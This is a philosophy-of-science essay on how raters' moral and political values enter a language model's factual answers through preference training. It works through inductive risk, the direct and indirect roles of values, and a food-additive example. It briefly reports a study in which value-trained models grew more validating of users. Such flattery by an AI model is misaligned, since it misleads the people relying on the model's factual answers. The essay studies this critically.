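# Whose reasoning rater values enter when a language model is preference-trained

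## Direct and indirect roles of values, and how preference training works

Preference training adjusts a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Raters (also called annotators or labelers) compare the model's answers, and the developer then changes the model so that it produces more answers like the ones they preferred. Raters' moral and political convictions can affect which answers they prefer, even on factual questions. The study *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) extracted values from existing preference datasets and trained models on them. Training on values such as open-mindedness and justice also made the models use more empathetic language and validate their users more. The study infers that ordinary training on such datasets changes models in ways that nobody intended.

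Someone who notices a slant in a model's factual answers may want to know whose value caused it and whether that influence is compatible with good reasoning. Since about 1950, philosophers of science have debated how values can properly influence a scientist's reasoning. They focused on non-epistemic values, which are moral, political or religious commitments rather than aims such as accuracy and consistency. One prominent answer separates two roles. A value has a direct role when it is itself a reason to accept or reject a claim, and an indirect role when it affects only how much evidence the claim needs. The distinction assumes a person who reasons. Preference training divides that person's work among several people and at least one computer model, so it is initially unclear whose reasoning a value could have entered.

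### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the premise that scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. In his examples, we demand a high degree of confirmation before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, because people may die if we are wrong. We demand much less before accepting, from a sample, that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects. Even if the evidence were equally good in both cases, it could still be right to pass the buckles and hold back the drug.

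Rudner observed that statistical practice involves the same decision. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts a one-in-twenty chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The choice between 5 per cent and 1 per cent depends on how much the researcher minds that kind of error, not on the mathematics.

One reply is that scientists need not accept a hypothesis, because they can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this and answered that reporting a probability of *p* means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again raises the question of how much evidence is sufficient. Richard Jeffrey nevertheless defended the reply in 1956, and the point is still contested. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but she argues anew for its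 conclusion in the case of experts who must communicate findings to policy makers, relying partly on the difference between private and public decisions. The argument has held up better in its general form. Brown and Stegenga examine Joyce Havstad's 2022 reconstruction, which they consider the best in the literature, and find that a small amendment makes it deductively valid, though they leave open whether its premises are true.

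The term "inductive risk" comes from Carl Hempel's *Science and Human Values* (1960), which also distinguishes value judgments from evidence, a distinction later work depends on. Suppose a scientist supports the claim that a radiation belt surrounds the earth with three things: readings from rocket-borne instruments, accepted theories for interpreting them, and the judgment that it is good to ascertain the truth. Everyone would dismiss the last item because it neither supports the hypothesis nor counts against it. On Hempel's view, values have no logical bearing on whether a claim is true.

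Values bear on the decision to accept a hypothesis. Hempel separated rules of confirmation, which specify what counts as evidence for a hypothesis and perhaps how strongly, from rules of acceptance, which specify how strong the evidence must be before science accepts the hypothesis. Scientists applying a rule of acceptance may correctly accept a true hypothesis or reject a false one, or they may mistakenly accept a false one or reject a true one. The chance of these errors is called inductive risk. To judge whether a rule of acceptance is good, we must first judge how bad each error would be.

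Hempel treated rules of acceptance as a special case of decision rules, and one standard decision rule is to choose the option with the best expected outcome. Under that rule the arithmetic is short. Suppose the evidence gives a claim the probability *p*. Let *f* be the harm of accepting the claim if it is false and *r* the harm of rejecting it if it is true, and count correct decisions as harmless. Accepting carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*f*, and rejecting carries an expected harm of *pr*. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

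*p* > *f* / (*f* + *r*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the claim needs a probability above 0.5. If false acceptance is nineteen times as bad as false rejection, the threshold rises to 0.95, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, to 0.99. Moral values affect *f* and *r* but not *p*, which is Hempel's point about confirmation in another form. He added that other decision rules, such as guarding against the worst possible outcome, can lead to a different choice in the same situation, so choosing a rule is partly a matter of values.

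Isaac Levi disagreed. He held that scientists should judge evidence by shared canons of inference, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and should disregard the harm a mistake could do to society. This view became the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values may influence which projects scientists take up and which methods they consider ethical, but not the inferences they draw. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2021), in *The Rightful Place of Science*, objects that the canons help scientists assess how strong the evidence is, but not whether it is strong enough to act on outside the laboratory.

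### The two roles

Building on Hempel, Douglas introduced the terms "direct" and "indirect" in a 2000 paper. Philosophers still dispute exactly how to define the distinction (Elliott 2011, *Direct and Indirect Roles for Values in Science*), but the central cases are clear enough to work with.

In *Values in Science*, Douglas gives two examples of values playing an acceptable direct role. One scientist takes up a project because the subject interests her. Another refuses to use a method because it would cause extreme suffering in the primates he experiments on. In each case the value is the reason for the choice, and the choice doesn't depend on any estimate of error. Douglas also allows values a direct role in deciding what to do with finished science, such as whether to develop a technology it has made possible.

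Douglas forbids a direct role for values when scientists characterise data and weigh evidence. If values could count as reasons there, wanting a drug to be safe would be evidence that it is, which is wishful thinking. She allows an indirect role at this stage and thinks it obligatory wherever the harm of an error is foreseeable. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she points to other professions that already work this way. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid sending a heart attack victim home, and courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

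Douglas's main scientific case is a study of dioxin, an environmental contaminant. Researchers dosed rats with it for two years, killed them, and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-evaluated the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Pathologists must classify even doubtful slides. Too many false negatives make dioxin appear less dangerous and lead to weak regulation, while too many false positives lead to needless regulation. Douglas holds that a pathologist may properly consider which error would be worse when deciding how much evidence to require. Calling a slide malignant out of dislike for the chemical industry would be improper, whatever the slide showed.

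The two roles can sound alike in conversation. Douglas considers it improper to reject an empirical claim because it disagrees with one's values, but proper to say that one's values and a concern about false positives lead one to want stronger evidence before accepting it. Someone who wants stronger evidence can specify what would be enough, and a value in this indirect role should matter less as the uncertainty shrinks.

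### From raters' comparisons to a trained model

A language model is first pre-trained to predict words from a very large body of human text. The pre-trained model continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a strong pre-trained model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Developers train such a model to follow instructions before they begin preference training, which most often takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides RLHF into four steps.

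The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common arrangement, in which a rater sees a question with two answers generated by a language model and chooses the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers may collect all the labels before training or keep collecting them as the model changes. Either way, raters judge answers generated during development, not the ones users later receive.

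If several raters judged the same pair of answers, the developer combines their labels. When seven out of ten raters prefer one answer, the developer can take a majority vote, which records a win for that answer and drops the three dissenters, or record that 70 per cent preferred it. Either method produces a single label for the group. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that this kind of training serves a hypothetical average user who represents no actual person particularly well.

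The developer next fits a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Fitting means adjusting the model until the answers raters preferred tend to score above the ones they rejected. Its practical purpose is to score answers that no rater has seen, since human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect.

In the last step, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the reference model, which is the language model as it was before this step.

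Current practice departs from this outline in two relevant ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference labels. AI systems also now supply many of the labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from AI feedback among current methods, and Lambert's book has sections on AI feedback and on language models as judges. In one such system, *Anyprefer* (2025), a judge model that uses outside tools helps produce the preference data. The system then uses feedback on the quality of the data to revise the prompts of both the judge and the model that wrote the answers.

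Preference training is also only one part of what developers do after pre-training. Lambert describes it as largely concerned with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. A direct role for values is harmless in matters of style. A rater who prefers the politer of two answers because politeness is good has made no mistake about evidence. A direct role becomes a problem when labels collected in the same way bear on whether a factual claim is true.

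### A question about a food additive

Suppose a language model in training produces two answers to the question of whether a certain food additive is safe at the doses regulators permit. Answer A is an unqualified yes, and answer B is that the evidence does not settle the question. A rater who distrusts industrial food prefers B, and other raters make similar choices on similar questions. The trained model then tends to give answers like B to questions about additives. A user who knows the toxicology finds that these answers express more doubt than the studies warrant and suspects that a value influenced them.

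The rater's distrust could have played a direct or an indirect role. One rater may think that industrial additives have no place in food and that no model should call one safe. This rater treats the conviction itself as a reason to reject the claim, so better studies would make no difference. Another may want stronger evidence because they think a false assurance would expose millions of people to harm every day, while a needless doubt would cost a manufacturer some sales. Both raters prefer B. A preference for A could likewise come from a liking for cheap processed food or from a considered worry about frightening people over nothing.

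Douglas denies that any position is neutral, and this applies to B even though B seems to assert nothing about the additive. There are risks in making a claim too early, in making it too late, and in saying nothing while waiting for more evidence. If the additive is safe and well studied, B misleads people too, and some of them may give up a useful food or pay more for a substitute. B is also a claim that the evidence falls short, and somebody had to decide how much evidence would be enough. Rudner's argument clearly applies to A, because A accepts a hypothesis outright. Whether it applies to B depends on how one reads B. If B only reports the state of the evidence, it falls under Rudner's disputed reply about probabilities. If B is a verdict that the evidence is not enough, it already contains the decision he was writing about.

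Real questions about safe doses raise the same problem. The dioxin study had 50 female rats at each dose, and at the lowest dose their tumour rate was not significantly different from that of undosed rats. This might mean that dioxin is harmless below some threshold. But Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that a group of 50 is too small to reveal an extra cancer in one rat out of a hundred, and an effect of that size would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Regulators had to assume either that a threshold existed or that it did not. Countries that assumed a threshold permitted levels about a hundred times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. So "safe at permitted doses" can rest on an assumption that the data do not settle, and two competent toxicologists who agree on every measurement might still disagree over A and B.

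### Four candidates for the reasoner

A toxicologist who is asked about the additive reads the studies, judges whether they are good enough, and states a conclusion. If a value affects the outcome, it is clear whose reasoning to examine. Douglas has considered dividing these tasks, so that scientists would handle the evidence and appointed specialists would decide when it was strong enough for a public statement. The idea alarms her, partly because someone would then have to watch the specialists to make sure they served the public. Preference training divides the tasks more finely, for engineering reasons and not to keep science pure, so there are four candidates for the toxicologist's role.

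Raters decide which of two finished answers is better. They may judge by the evidence about the additive, by tone, or by a conviction about food. Of the parties whose reasoning the values might enter, only the raters certainly hold such convictions, but they do not write the answer or tell the user anything.

The developer decides who the raters are, what instructions they receive, and how their labels are checked and combined. Coyne notes that technical reports often give only a partial justification for these choices, or state none. An instruction to prefer the more cautious answer on health questions would set a standard of evidence for thousands of answers at once, even if the person who wrote it had never read a study of any additive.

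The reward model combines raters' many separate choices into one standard. It determines how much better one answer scores than another, including answers about additives that no rater compared. But it is doubtful that a function that outputs a number has any reasoning for values to enter, and a pipeline that uses DPO has no separate reward model.

The trained model writes the answer that the user reads, and it is the only one of the four candidates that states a conclusion about the additive to anyone. Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning first, so this candidate looks the most like Rudner's scientist. Yet raters and developers may have set the standard of evidence in its answers before the user asked anything. Where an AI system supplied the labels, the rater was also a model of this kind, with preferences shaped by its own earlier training.

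## Deciding what counts as a value entering someone's reasoning

All four candidates help to produce the answer about the additive, so someone could claim that a value entered at any of them. The plausibility of this claim depends on what "entering" means. Every candidate qualifies if the value only has to affect the result, but some may not if the reasoner has to treat the value as a reason. Philosophers have had trouble settling which meaning is right even for human scientists, who certainly do reason.

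### Three readings of the two roles

Elliott found that philosophers had distinguished the direct and indirect roles of values in at least three ways. The three distinctions mostly classify ordinary cases the same way, but they differ on what a person must be able to do before a value can play either role in their reasoning.

The logical reading comes from Hempel's point that values bear on the rules for accepting hypotheses but are never evidence for them. Strictly, then, nobody can give a value a direct role in evaluating a hypothesis. People can only mistakenly treat a value as evidence. In Elliott's example, a group of scientists claims that a theory is more likely to be true because it would promote feminist causes. To make or avoid this mistake, a reasoner has to judge how well the evidence supports a claim and decide how much support is enough. A rater who picks answer B because it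 sounds more modest may not have done either.

Elliott considers this reading conceptually strong but notes a complication raised by the philosopher Helen Longino. Data count as evidence for a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and values can influence which assumptions scientists hold. The logical reading therefore works only when the assumptions are already fixed. In the additive case, one such assumption is that a harmless threshold dose exists. Two toxicologists who disagree about that assumption will disagree about what the rat data show before either asks how much evidence is enough.

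On a second reading, a value has a direct role when it contributes to belief and an indirect role when it contributes to acceptance. Believing a claim means taking it to be true, while accepting it means relying on it or asserting it for some purpose. The philosopher Ronald Giere made a similar distinction when he argued that it may be wrong to believe a theory because it fits a moral ideal, yet reasonable to rely on it in policy. A regulator might believe that an additive is probably harmless and still decline to treat it as harmless when licensing baby food.

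This reading requires the reasoner to keep two attitudes towards the same claim apart, belief and acceptance. Elliott doubts that scientists usually can. Most epistemologists describe belief as a state people find themselves in and acceptance as something they decide on in view of their aims. But the American pragmatists thought of beliefs as rules for action, which leaves little difference between the two. Acceptance also comes in several kinds, such as considering a theory worth pursuing or using it as a convenient simplification. Elliott concludes that it may be too early to tell how useful this reading is. It is also awkward to apply to a language model, which produces assertions but may have no beliefs behind them.

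On the third reading, a value has an indirect role if it bears on the consequences of the claim being wrong, and a direct role if it bears on the consequences the scientist intends to bring about by accepting the claim. Elliott imagines scientists who wrongly declare a pesticide fairly safe, after which regulators permit wide exposure and cancers increase. Although the cancers follow quite directly from the announcement, they are a consequence of error, so a scientist who worried about them beforehand would have been using values indirectly. Because a direct role depends on what the scientist intends, a value could not have a direct role in the reasoning of something without intentions.

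The reading about consequences requires the most self-knowledge, because the same activity can belong to either role. On the logical reading, the roles belong to different activities, weighing evidence and setting a standard. Elliott describes a regulatory scientist who hates the chemical industry and chooses a dose-response model, a formula relating dose to harm, that tends to overestimate how harmful chemicals are. His motive may be to avoid clearing a dangerous chemical or to cost the industry money. The model and the estimate are the same in both cases, and he might be unable to say which motive he acted on.

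Elliott also asks why scientists should consider the harm an error would do but ignore the good or harm that would follow from a correct conclusion. Douglas's answer depends on her moral view that scientists have a duty not to be reckless or negligent, but little or no duty to produce the best outcome for society. On this reading, someone who thought scientists should weigh every consequence of what they assert would have no reason to make the distinction.

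Douglas has since replied that the distinction is mainly logical and concerns whether the evidence is sufficient for a claim. The consequences of error matter because they help someone decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. Her reply also makes the distinction easier to apply to systems other than people. A system could conceivably weigh evidence and have a standard for how much is enough without intending anything, although it remains to be shown that any part of preference training does so.

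### Causes, motives and justifications

All three readings are about how a person handles values while reasoning. But a value can also influence a choice without the chooser considering it. Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four things that people may mean when they call a choice value-laden:

- A value justifies the choice, which means that it really does count in the choice's favour.
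- A value motivates the choice, consciously or not.
- Somebody's holding a value causally influences the choice.
- The choice helps or harms something valuable, whatever led to it.

Ward uses the example of Peter, who becomes a vegetarian, to show that what justifies a decision can differ from what motivates it. His decision is good for the climate and for animals, and it makes him more like his friends, who don't eat meat. All three considerations justify the decision, but only the wish to fit in motivates him. To illustrate the last sense, she imagines city commissioners who build pickleball courts in a park and worsen old rivalries in the town. Their decision affects community cohesion even if none of them considered it.

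The causal sense matters most for preference training, and Ward illustrates it with a family getting a dog. Keira wants to save money, so she lists the ten cheapest dogs at the local shelter. She gives the list to her son Randall, who looks at the photographs and chooses the cutest. Keira's frugality influenced which dog the family got, but it was not one of Randall's motives.

Ward's scientific example has the same structure. In 2015, officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, were concerned that biomedical research had historically excluded female organisms, so they adopted a policy that encourages researchers to collect data on sex and break down their results by it. The policy has since shaped a large number of choices about which projects to pursue, what data to collect and how to analyse and present them. In Ward's view, the officials'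 concern for equality causally influenced those choices, even where the researchers do not share that concern or do not know it motivated the policy.

In both examples the value was somebody's motive at an earlier stage. Keira treated frugality as a reason when she made the list, so it properly had a direct role in her choice. It had neither role in Randall's judgment of which dog was cutest. A rater's conviction might likewise be the rater's reason for preferring answer B, and then influence the reward model and the trained model without being a reason for anything either model does.

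But the comparison with Randall may not hold, because Keira only limited his options, whereas preference training changes the model that produces the answers. If Keira had praised Randall for years whenever he chose something cheap, he might have come to care about price himself, or he might just have learned to pick whatever pleased her. The dog example shows that a value can shape a choice from outside the chooser's reasoning, but we can't tell from it whether a trained model is in Randall's position.

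Knowing what kind of thing the original value was also does not help much. Elliott and Korf, in *Values in Science: What Are Values Anyway?*, warn against equating what values are with what they do. The same belief about what is desirable can justify a choice in one context, motivate one in another, and act only as a cause in a third. They add that institutions can set criteria for choice even if the individual scientists who work under them do not see what the criteria promote as desirable. So a rater's sincere moral belief may later act only as a cause, and a rater who applies a developer's criterion need not share the value behind it.

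Philosophers disagree about whether motives are causes of action. If they are, a value causes every choice it motivates. Even then, a value can cause a choice without motivating it, as Randall's case shows. Evidence that raters' convictions changed a model's answers would therefore show that the convictions were a cause, but not whether the model has a motive.

Ward (2021), in *On "Value-Laden" Science*, concludes that the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as the claim that scientists need values to justify choices that carry a risk of error. On this interpretation, Rudner's argument applies to an unqualified "yes, the additive is safe" even if no one involved in producing that answer thought about the consequences of being wrong. Defending the answer would still require a judgment that the evidence was good enough given the stakes.

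Some critics of the argument from inductive risk, including Gregor Betz, observe that a scientist whose evidence leaves a choice open could always roll a die, so values need not be involved. P. D. Magnus replies that people decide to randomise for practical reasons, as when someone flips a coin between two restaurants to save time. Ward thinks the success of the objection depends on what "value-laden" means. The option of rolling a die refutes the claim that values must motivate the scientist's choice of one option over another. It doesn't refute the claim that the choice affects people, because a decision with serious effects has them however it is made. And it removes the need to justify the choice by values only because the scientist has given up justifying it. Similarly, even if no value motivated a model's answer, defending that answer might still require one.

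### The uncertainty test

If motives are hard to observe, one can look instead at how a person responds to evidence. Douglas argues in *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning* that more evidence can always make a value in an indirect role less significant, because the value only serves to weigh the uncertainty. A value in a direct role is a reason by itself, so reducing the uncertainty does not weaken it. The uncertainty test is therefore to check whether more evidence makes the value matter less. Douglas suspects a direct role when experts do not change their views when given new evidence, cannot say what evidence would convince them, or are known to have suppressed evidence they disliked.

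Hempel's arithmetic shows why the test should work. The threshold for accepting a claim was *f* / (*f* + *r*), with *f* the harm of false acceptance and *r* that of false rejection. As long as *r* is greater than zero, this threshold is below 1, and strong enough evidence will reach it. Now suppose that the person also gets some benefit *h* from rejecting the claim, whether or not it is true. A rater who dislikes the food industry might enjoy any verdict that embarrasses it. Accepting still has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*f*, but the expected cost of rejecting falls to *pr* − *h*. Accepting is now better only when

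*p* > (*f* + *h*) / (*f* + *r*).

With *f* at 19 and *r* at 1, the threshold is 0.95 when *h* is 0, 0.975 when *h* is 0.5, and 1 when *h* is 1. At a threshold of 1, the person shows the unresponsiveness the test is meant to detect, because no evidence short of certainty could persuade them.

The same formula shows a weakness in the test. Someone who has no grudge against the industry but considers false acceptance 39 times as bad as false rejection also has a threshold of 0.975, so this person and the one with the small grudge would reach the same verdict on any body of evidence. The test can detect a value that overrides the evidence, but a weaker value in a direct role can look the same as a slightly stricter standard of evidence.

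Elliott raises two objections of his own. The first is that waiting to see how someone's views change as evidence accumulates can take too long to help with a current dispute. This matters less for a language model, because a tester can vary the evidence in the question at will. The second objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a scientist whose conclusions do not change can say that an error in this case would be especially dire, so the remaining uncertainty still matters. Under the formula, someone who considers false acceptance 9,999 times as bad as false rejection needs a probability above 0.9999 to accept a claim, and few toxicological studies could supply it.

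Asking such people what moved them may not help. Elliott argues that people often don't see their own motives clearly. Most scientists also agree that values are not evidence, which gives them a strong incentive to believe they haven't treated them as evidence. A scientist accused of this can say that he accepted the theory for practical purposes without believing it, or that his standard of evidence is stricter than his colleagues'. He may be lying, or sincere and wrong. His colleagues have only his report to go on, and journals do not usually ask authors how their ethical views affected their analysis.

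For these reasons, Elliott is more confident in the distinction as an ideal than as a way of policing science. A person can agree that values should not serve as evidence and still doubt that anyone can reliably detect when they do. He recommends supplementing the distinction with forums, such as government advisory committees and working groups that include members of the public, where people can discuss which values are influencing a piece of research and whether they should.

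Hicks (2014), in *A New Direction for Science and Values*, discusses two cases in which values could have played either a direct or an indirect role. In research on the painkiller Vioxx, a drug company's scientists classified the death of an apparent heart attack victim as having an unknown cause. Perhaps commercial values led them to distort the evidence, which would be a direct role. But one can also describe the company as having set a very high standard for evidence of harm and a very low one for evidence of benefit, because it feared losing money more than it feared other errors, which would be an indirect role. Similarly, feminist archaeologists who rejected male-centred theories about the past may have demanded better evidence for those theories, an indirect role, or rejected them simply for being male-centred, a direct one.

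Hicks thinks that something had obviously gone wrong in the drug case. On this view, an account is not much use if someone must reconstruct the researchers' private reasoning before it can be used to identify the problem. Douglas answers that nobody has to intuit a scientist's reasoning in each instance, because patterns of argument over time can reveal enough. If a scientist refuses to change his position as evidence comes in, either a value is playing a direct role or he is weighing the errors in an extreme way, for instance by caring a great deal about false positives and not at all about false negatives. (In Hempel's formula, that means setting *r* to zero, which puts the threshold at 1 without any change in *h*.) Either way, she says, other people have good grounds not to rely on him.

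Her answer works well for the drug company. If the company really did value its profits that far above patients' safety, nobody should trust its verdicts, whichever role the values played. Her answer is less helpful to someone who wants to know which role they played. When a model still doubts an additive after several good studies, the user has reason to distrust its answer, but cannot tell from this alone whether a conviction has replaced evidence or somebody has set an impossibly high standard of proof.

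Douglas's historical examples have a similar limitation. She says the authorities who rejected Galileo's claims because they disliked them gave their preferences a direct role. If they had only asked for more evidence, she thinks, we would remember the case as an ordinary scientific dispute. But they could have kept asking indefinitely, and a request for evidence indicates an indirect role only if some obtainable evidence would satisfy it.

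### Whether a direct role is always a mistake

Failing the uncertainty test is a fault only if values should never directly support a scientific claim. Lewens (2025), in *Towards a Direct Role for Values in the Heart of Science*, argues that sometimes they should. He agrees that wishing for something is not evidence of it, but says that moral argument is not a form of wishing. Someone who argues that a vaccine experiment on rats is justified has to cite relevant considerations, such as the vaccine's benefits and the rats' suffering. The cuteness of rodents and the need to relieve the researchers' boredom are irrelevant.

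Lewens combines this point, which he takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, with Anna Alexandrova's work on "mixed" hypotheses. These are empirical hypotheses containing at least one term whose definition presupposes a value judgment. One example is the claim that happiness does not always promote well-being. Assessing it requires some view of what well-being is, and that view is partly ethical. If scientists legitimately investigate such hypotheses, it seems that good ethical reasoning should be able to be part of the case for them.

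Lewens sets out how Douglas could answer. Values may help scientists decide how to define a term, but once they have defined it, only evidence can show whether the hypothesis is true. Public Health England, then the national public health agency, initially counted any death after a positive COVID-19 test as a COVID-19 death, and later changed its daily reports to count only deaths within 28 days of a test. An official explained that the agency had chosen the first method to avoid underestimating deaths early in the pandemic, which is a value-based reason for a definition. But under either definition, checking whether there were thirty deaths in a month only requires counting them. Douglas could therefore say that the direct role belongs to a preparatory stage, where she already permits it. Her recent wording fits this answer, since she says that normative claims cannot confirm *descriptive*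 claims.

Lewens thinks the answer fails when the choice of a definition is itself the scientific question. In 2012 Richard Frankham and other conservation biologists compared definitions of a species by how well they would serve conservation. One definition treats a population as a separate species if it has a common ancestry and biologists can tell it apart from other populations. Habitat loss often breaks a species into small, isolated groups, which drift apart genetically until biologists can distinguish them, even though they could still interbreed. If conservationists regard each group as a species, they will be reluctant to bring in mates from another group, and inbreeding will get worse. A definition that is too broad encourages crosses between very distant populations, whose offspring may be poorly adapted to any environment.

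Frankham and his colleagues recommended the biological species concept, which puts organisms in the same species if they can breed with each other, because it avoids both extremes. They gave the benefit to biodiversity as a reason for their conclusion, so a value played a direct role. But the argument also depends on facts about genetics and habitats, and new facts could overturn it. A defender of Douglas might say that this kind of argument is not science. Lewens responds that salaried scientists wrote the paper and published it in a scientific journal. If we exclude it by definition, the ban on direct roles becomes trivially true.

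His argument is persuasive for claims about which concept scientists should use. He leaves open whether values could also support purely descriptive claims, and nothing in the species case suggests that a moral conviction could support the claim that an additive causes tumours in rats. The word "safe" falls between these cases because it refers partly to a measurable risk and partly to how much risk is tolerable. A rater who says that no avoidable risk in food is safe may be arguing about what is tolerable, and better toxicology would not refute that argument. If the rater and the user agreed that "safe" meant fewer than one extra cancer per million people, the same conviction would no longer be a reason for any answer. Anyone applying the uncertainty test therefore has to fix the meaning of the disputed word first, or a disagreement about definitions will look like a refusal to consider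 evidence.

### Questions for each candidate

These distinctions presuppose different abilities, and a candidate may have one without the others. A written guideline can set a standard of evidence even though it can't weigh evidence, and a rater can have strong motives without ever considering how much evidence would be enough. Elliott's doubts about introspection also suggest that being able to give reasons differs from having acted on them. It is therefore better to ask four separate questions about each candidate (the rater, the developer, the reward model and the trained model) than to ask whether it "reasons".

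| Question | Why it matters | What follows if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does it weigh evidence about the claim? | Only something that weighs evidence can mistake a value for evidence. | A value may still affect its output, but not by distorting its assessment of the evidence. |
| Can it hold a motive? | The motivating sense requires one, and so does any distinction between intended consequences and consequences of error. | The value can at most be a cause, as Keira's frugality was of Randall's choice. |
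| Can it give reasons? | Others can then examine its justification and ask what evidence would change its verdict. | Observers have only its pattern of responses to evidence. |
| Does it set a threshold for enough evidence? | A value in an indirect role works by raising or lowering this threshold. | Any threshold in the final answer came from somewhere else. |

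## What a rater's choice shows about the rater's values

A developer who collects preference labels usually asks raters which of two answers is better, not whether a claim is true. Raters are people and can weigh evidence, hold motives and give reasons, but they can choose between two answers to a toxicology question without having any opinion about toxicology.

Developers often leave the meaning of "better" open. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that those aiming for high-quality output seldom discussed whether people agree on what high quality is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told one group of crowdworkers to score 900 texts, most of them by language models, using whatever criteria seemed important. A separate group marked the same texts for ten kinds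 of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a text's overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

Even a rater who tries to judge the claim itself may be unable to set a standard of evidence for it. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, imagines a philosopher who helps biologists survey a rainforest for a particular kind of grasshopper. She is attentive but inexperienced, and does not know how often she misses a grasshopper or misidentifies one. Magnus finds it implausible that her reports reflect her own weighing of these errors, because she cannot estimate how likely they are. A rater with no training in toxicology may be in the same position when the question is about a food additive.

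### Four raters and one pair of answers

Suppose, though, that a rater does consider whether the additive is safe at permitted doses, and gives that claim a probability *p*. Let answer A, the unqualified yes, be worth 1 to the rater if the claim is true and −*c* if it is false, so that *c* measures how bad a false assurance would be. Let *b* be whatever the rater gains simply from having people believe that the additive is safe, whether or not it is. Answer B, that the evidence does not settle the question, is worth 0 either way. The expected worth of A is then

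*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* + *b*,

and the rater picks A when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (1 + *c*).

This is the earlier formula for someone who benefits from rejecting a claim, except that the benefit comes from accepting it. A conviction plays an indirect role if it affects only *c* and a direct role if it makes *b* nonzero. Four raters show the difference.

| Rater | *c* | *b* | Cut-off | Choice at *p* = 0.7 | Choice at *p* = 0 |
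|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | B | B |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | A | B |
| 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A | B |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −0.2 | A | A |

Rater 1 thinks a false assurance is four times as bad as a true one is good, so picks A only above a probability of 0.8 and picks B at 0.7. Rater 2 gives the two equal weight, which puts the cut-off at 0.5, and picks A. Rater 3 is as worried about false assurances as rater 1, but likes cheap processed food and would like people to stop worrying about it. That wish lowers rater 3's cut-off from 0.8 to 0.5, so rater 3 also picks A. Raters 2 and 3 would give the same labels at every probability, although only rater 3 treats a wish as a reason to back the claim. The same was true of the small grudge and the stricter standard in the earlier example, which also produced identical labels.

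The same problem arises for any cut-off *t* strictly between 0 and 1, because a rater with *b* = 0 and *c* = *t* / (1 − *t*) has exactly that cut-off. A purely indirect explanation is therefore available for any rater who switches from B to A somewhere between certainty that the claim is false and certainty that it is true.

Rater 4, by contrast, assigns a loss of 4 to a false assurance but a gain of 5 to having people believe it, and so picks A while knowing that the additive is unsafe. No level of concern about error could explain that choice. Conversely, a rater with *b* below −1 picks B even when certain that the additive is safe. The uncertainty test can identify both raters only if someone shows them a claim whose truth is beyond doubt and they accept that it is. A rater who picks A because he disbelieves the experimenter's evidence does not share rater 4's reason for the choice.

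A conviction can also influence the label without changing *c* or *b*. Magnus separates the value of believing a claim from the value of its being true, and considers the second irrelevant to what one should believe. The arithmetic supports this view. If it would be good for the additive to be safe, that benefit doesn't depend on which answer the rater picks, so it adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. It can affect the choice only by distorting *p*, which is the wishful thinking that Douglas warns against. For example, if rater 1 is hopeful enough to read evidence that supports 0.7 as supporting 0.85, rater 1 picks A.

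An attention check in the study by Hosking and colleagues suggests that general impressions can distort judgments of fact. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. There was no reason to expect more falsehoods in these irrelevant answers, but the crowdworkers marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. The researchers suspect that people first form an opinion of an answer's overall quality, which then affects how they judge each error. A rater's dislike of what an answer implies about food might have the same effect, though the experiment did not test that.

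### Why a rating scale does not settle it

Some developers collect scores instead of choices, and a score might seem to reveal more. At *p* = 0.7, answer A is worth 0.4 to rater 2 and 1 to rater 3, so rater 3 should score it higher.

But rater 3 gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 from a true assurance and 1.5 − 4 = −2.5 from a false one. These are 2.5 times rater 2's values of 1 and −1, so rater 3's scores will be 2.5 times rater 2's whatever the evidence. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether rater 3 has a conviction about food or just uses more of the scale.

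In PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people across 75 countries, participants moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100. *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that participants did not see the scores, which kept them from anchoring on particular numbers. It also means that they had no common standard for making one person's 80 equivalent to another's. The scores would help only if an analyst knew independently how much each rater valued a true assurance, apart from any wish to have it believed.

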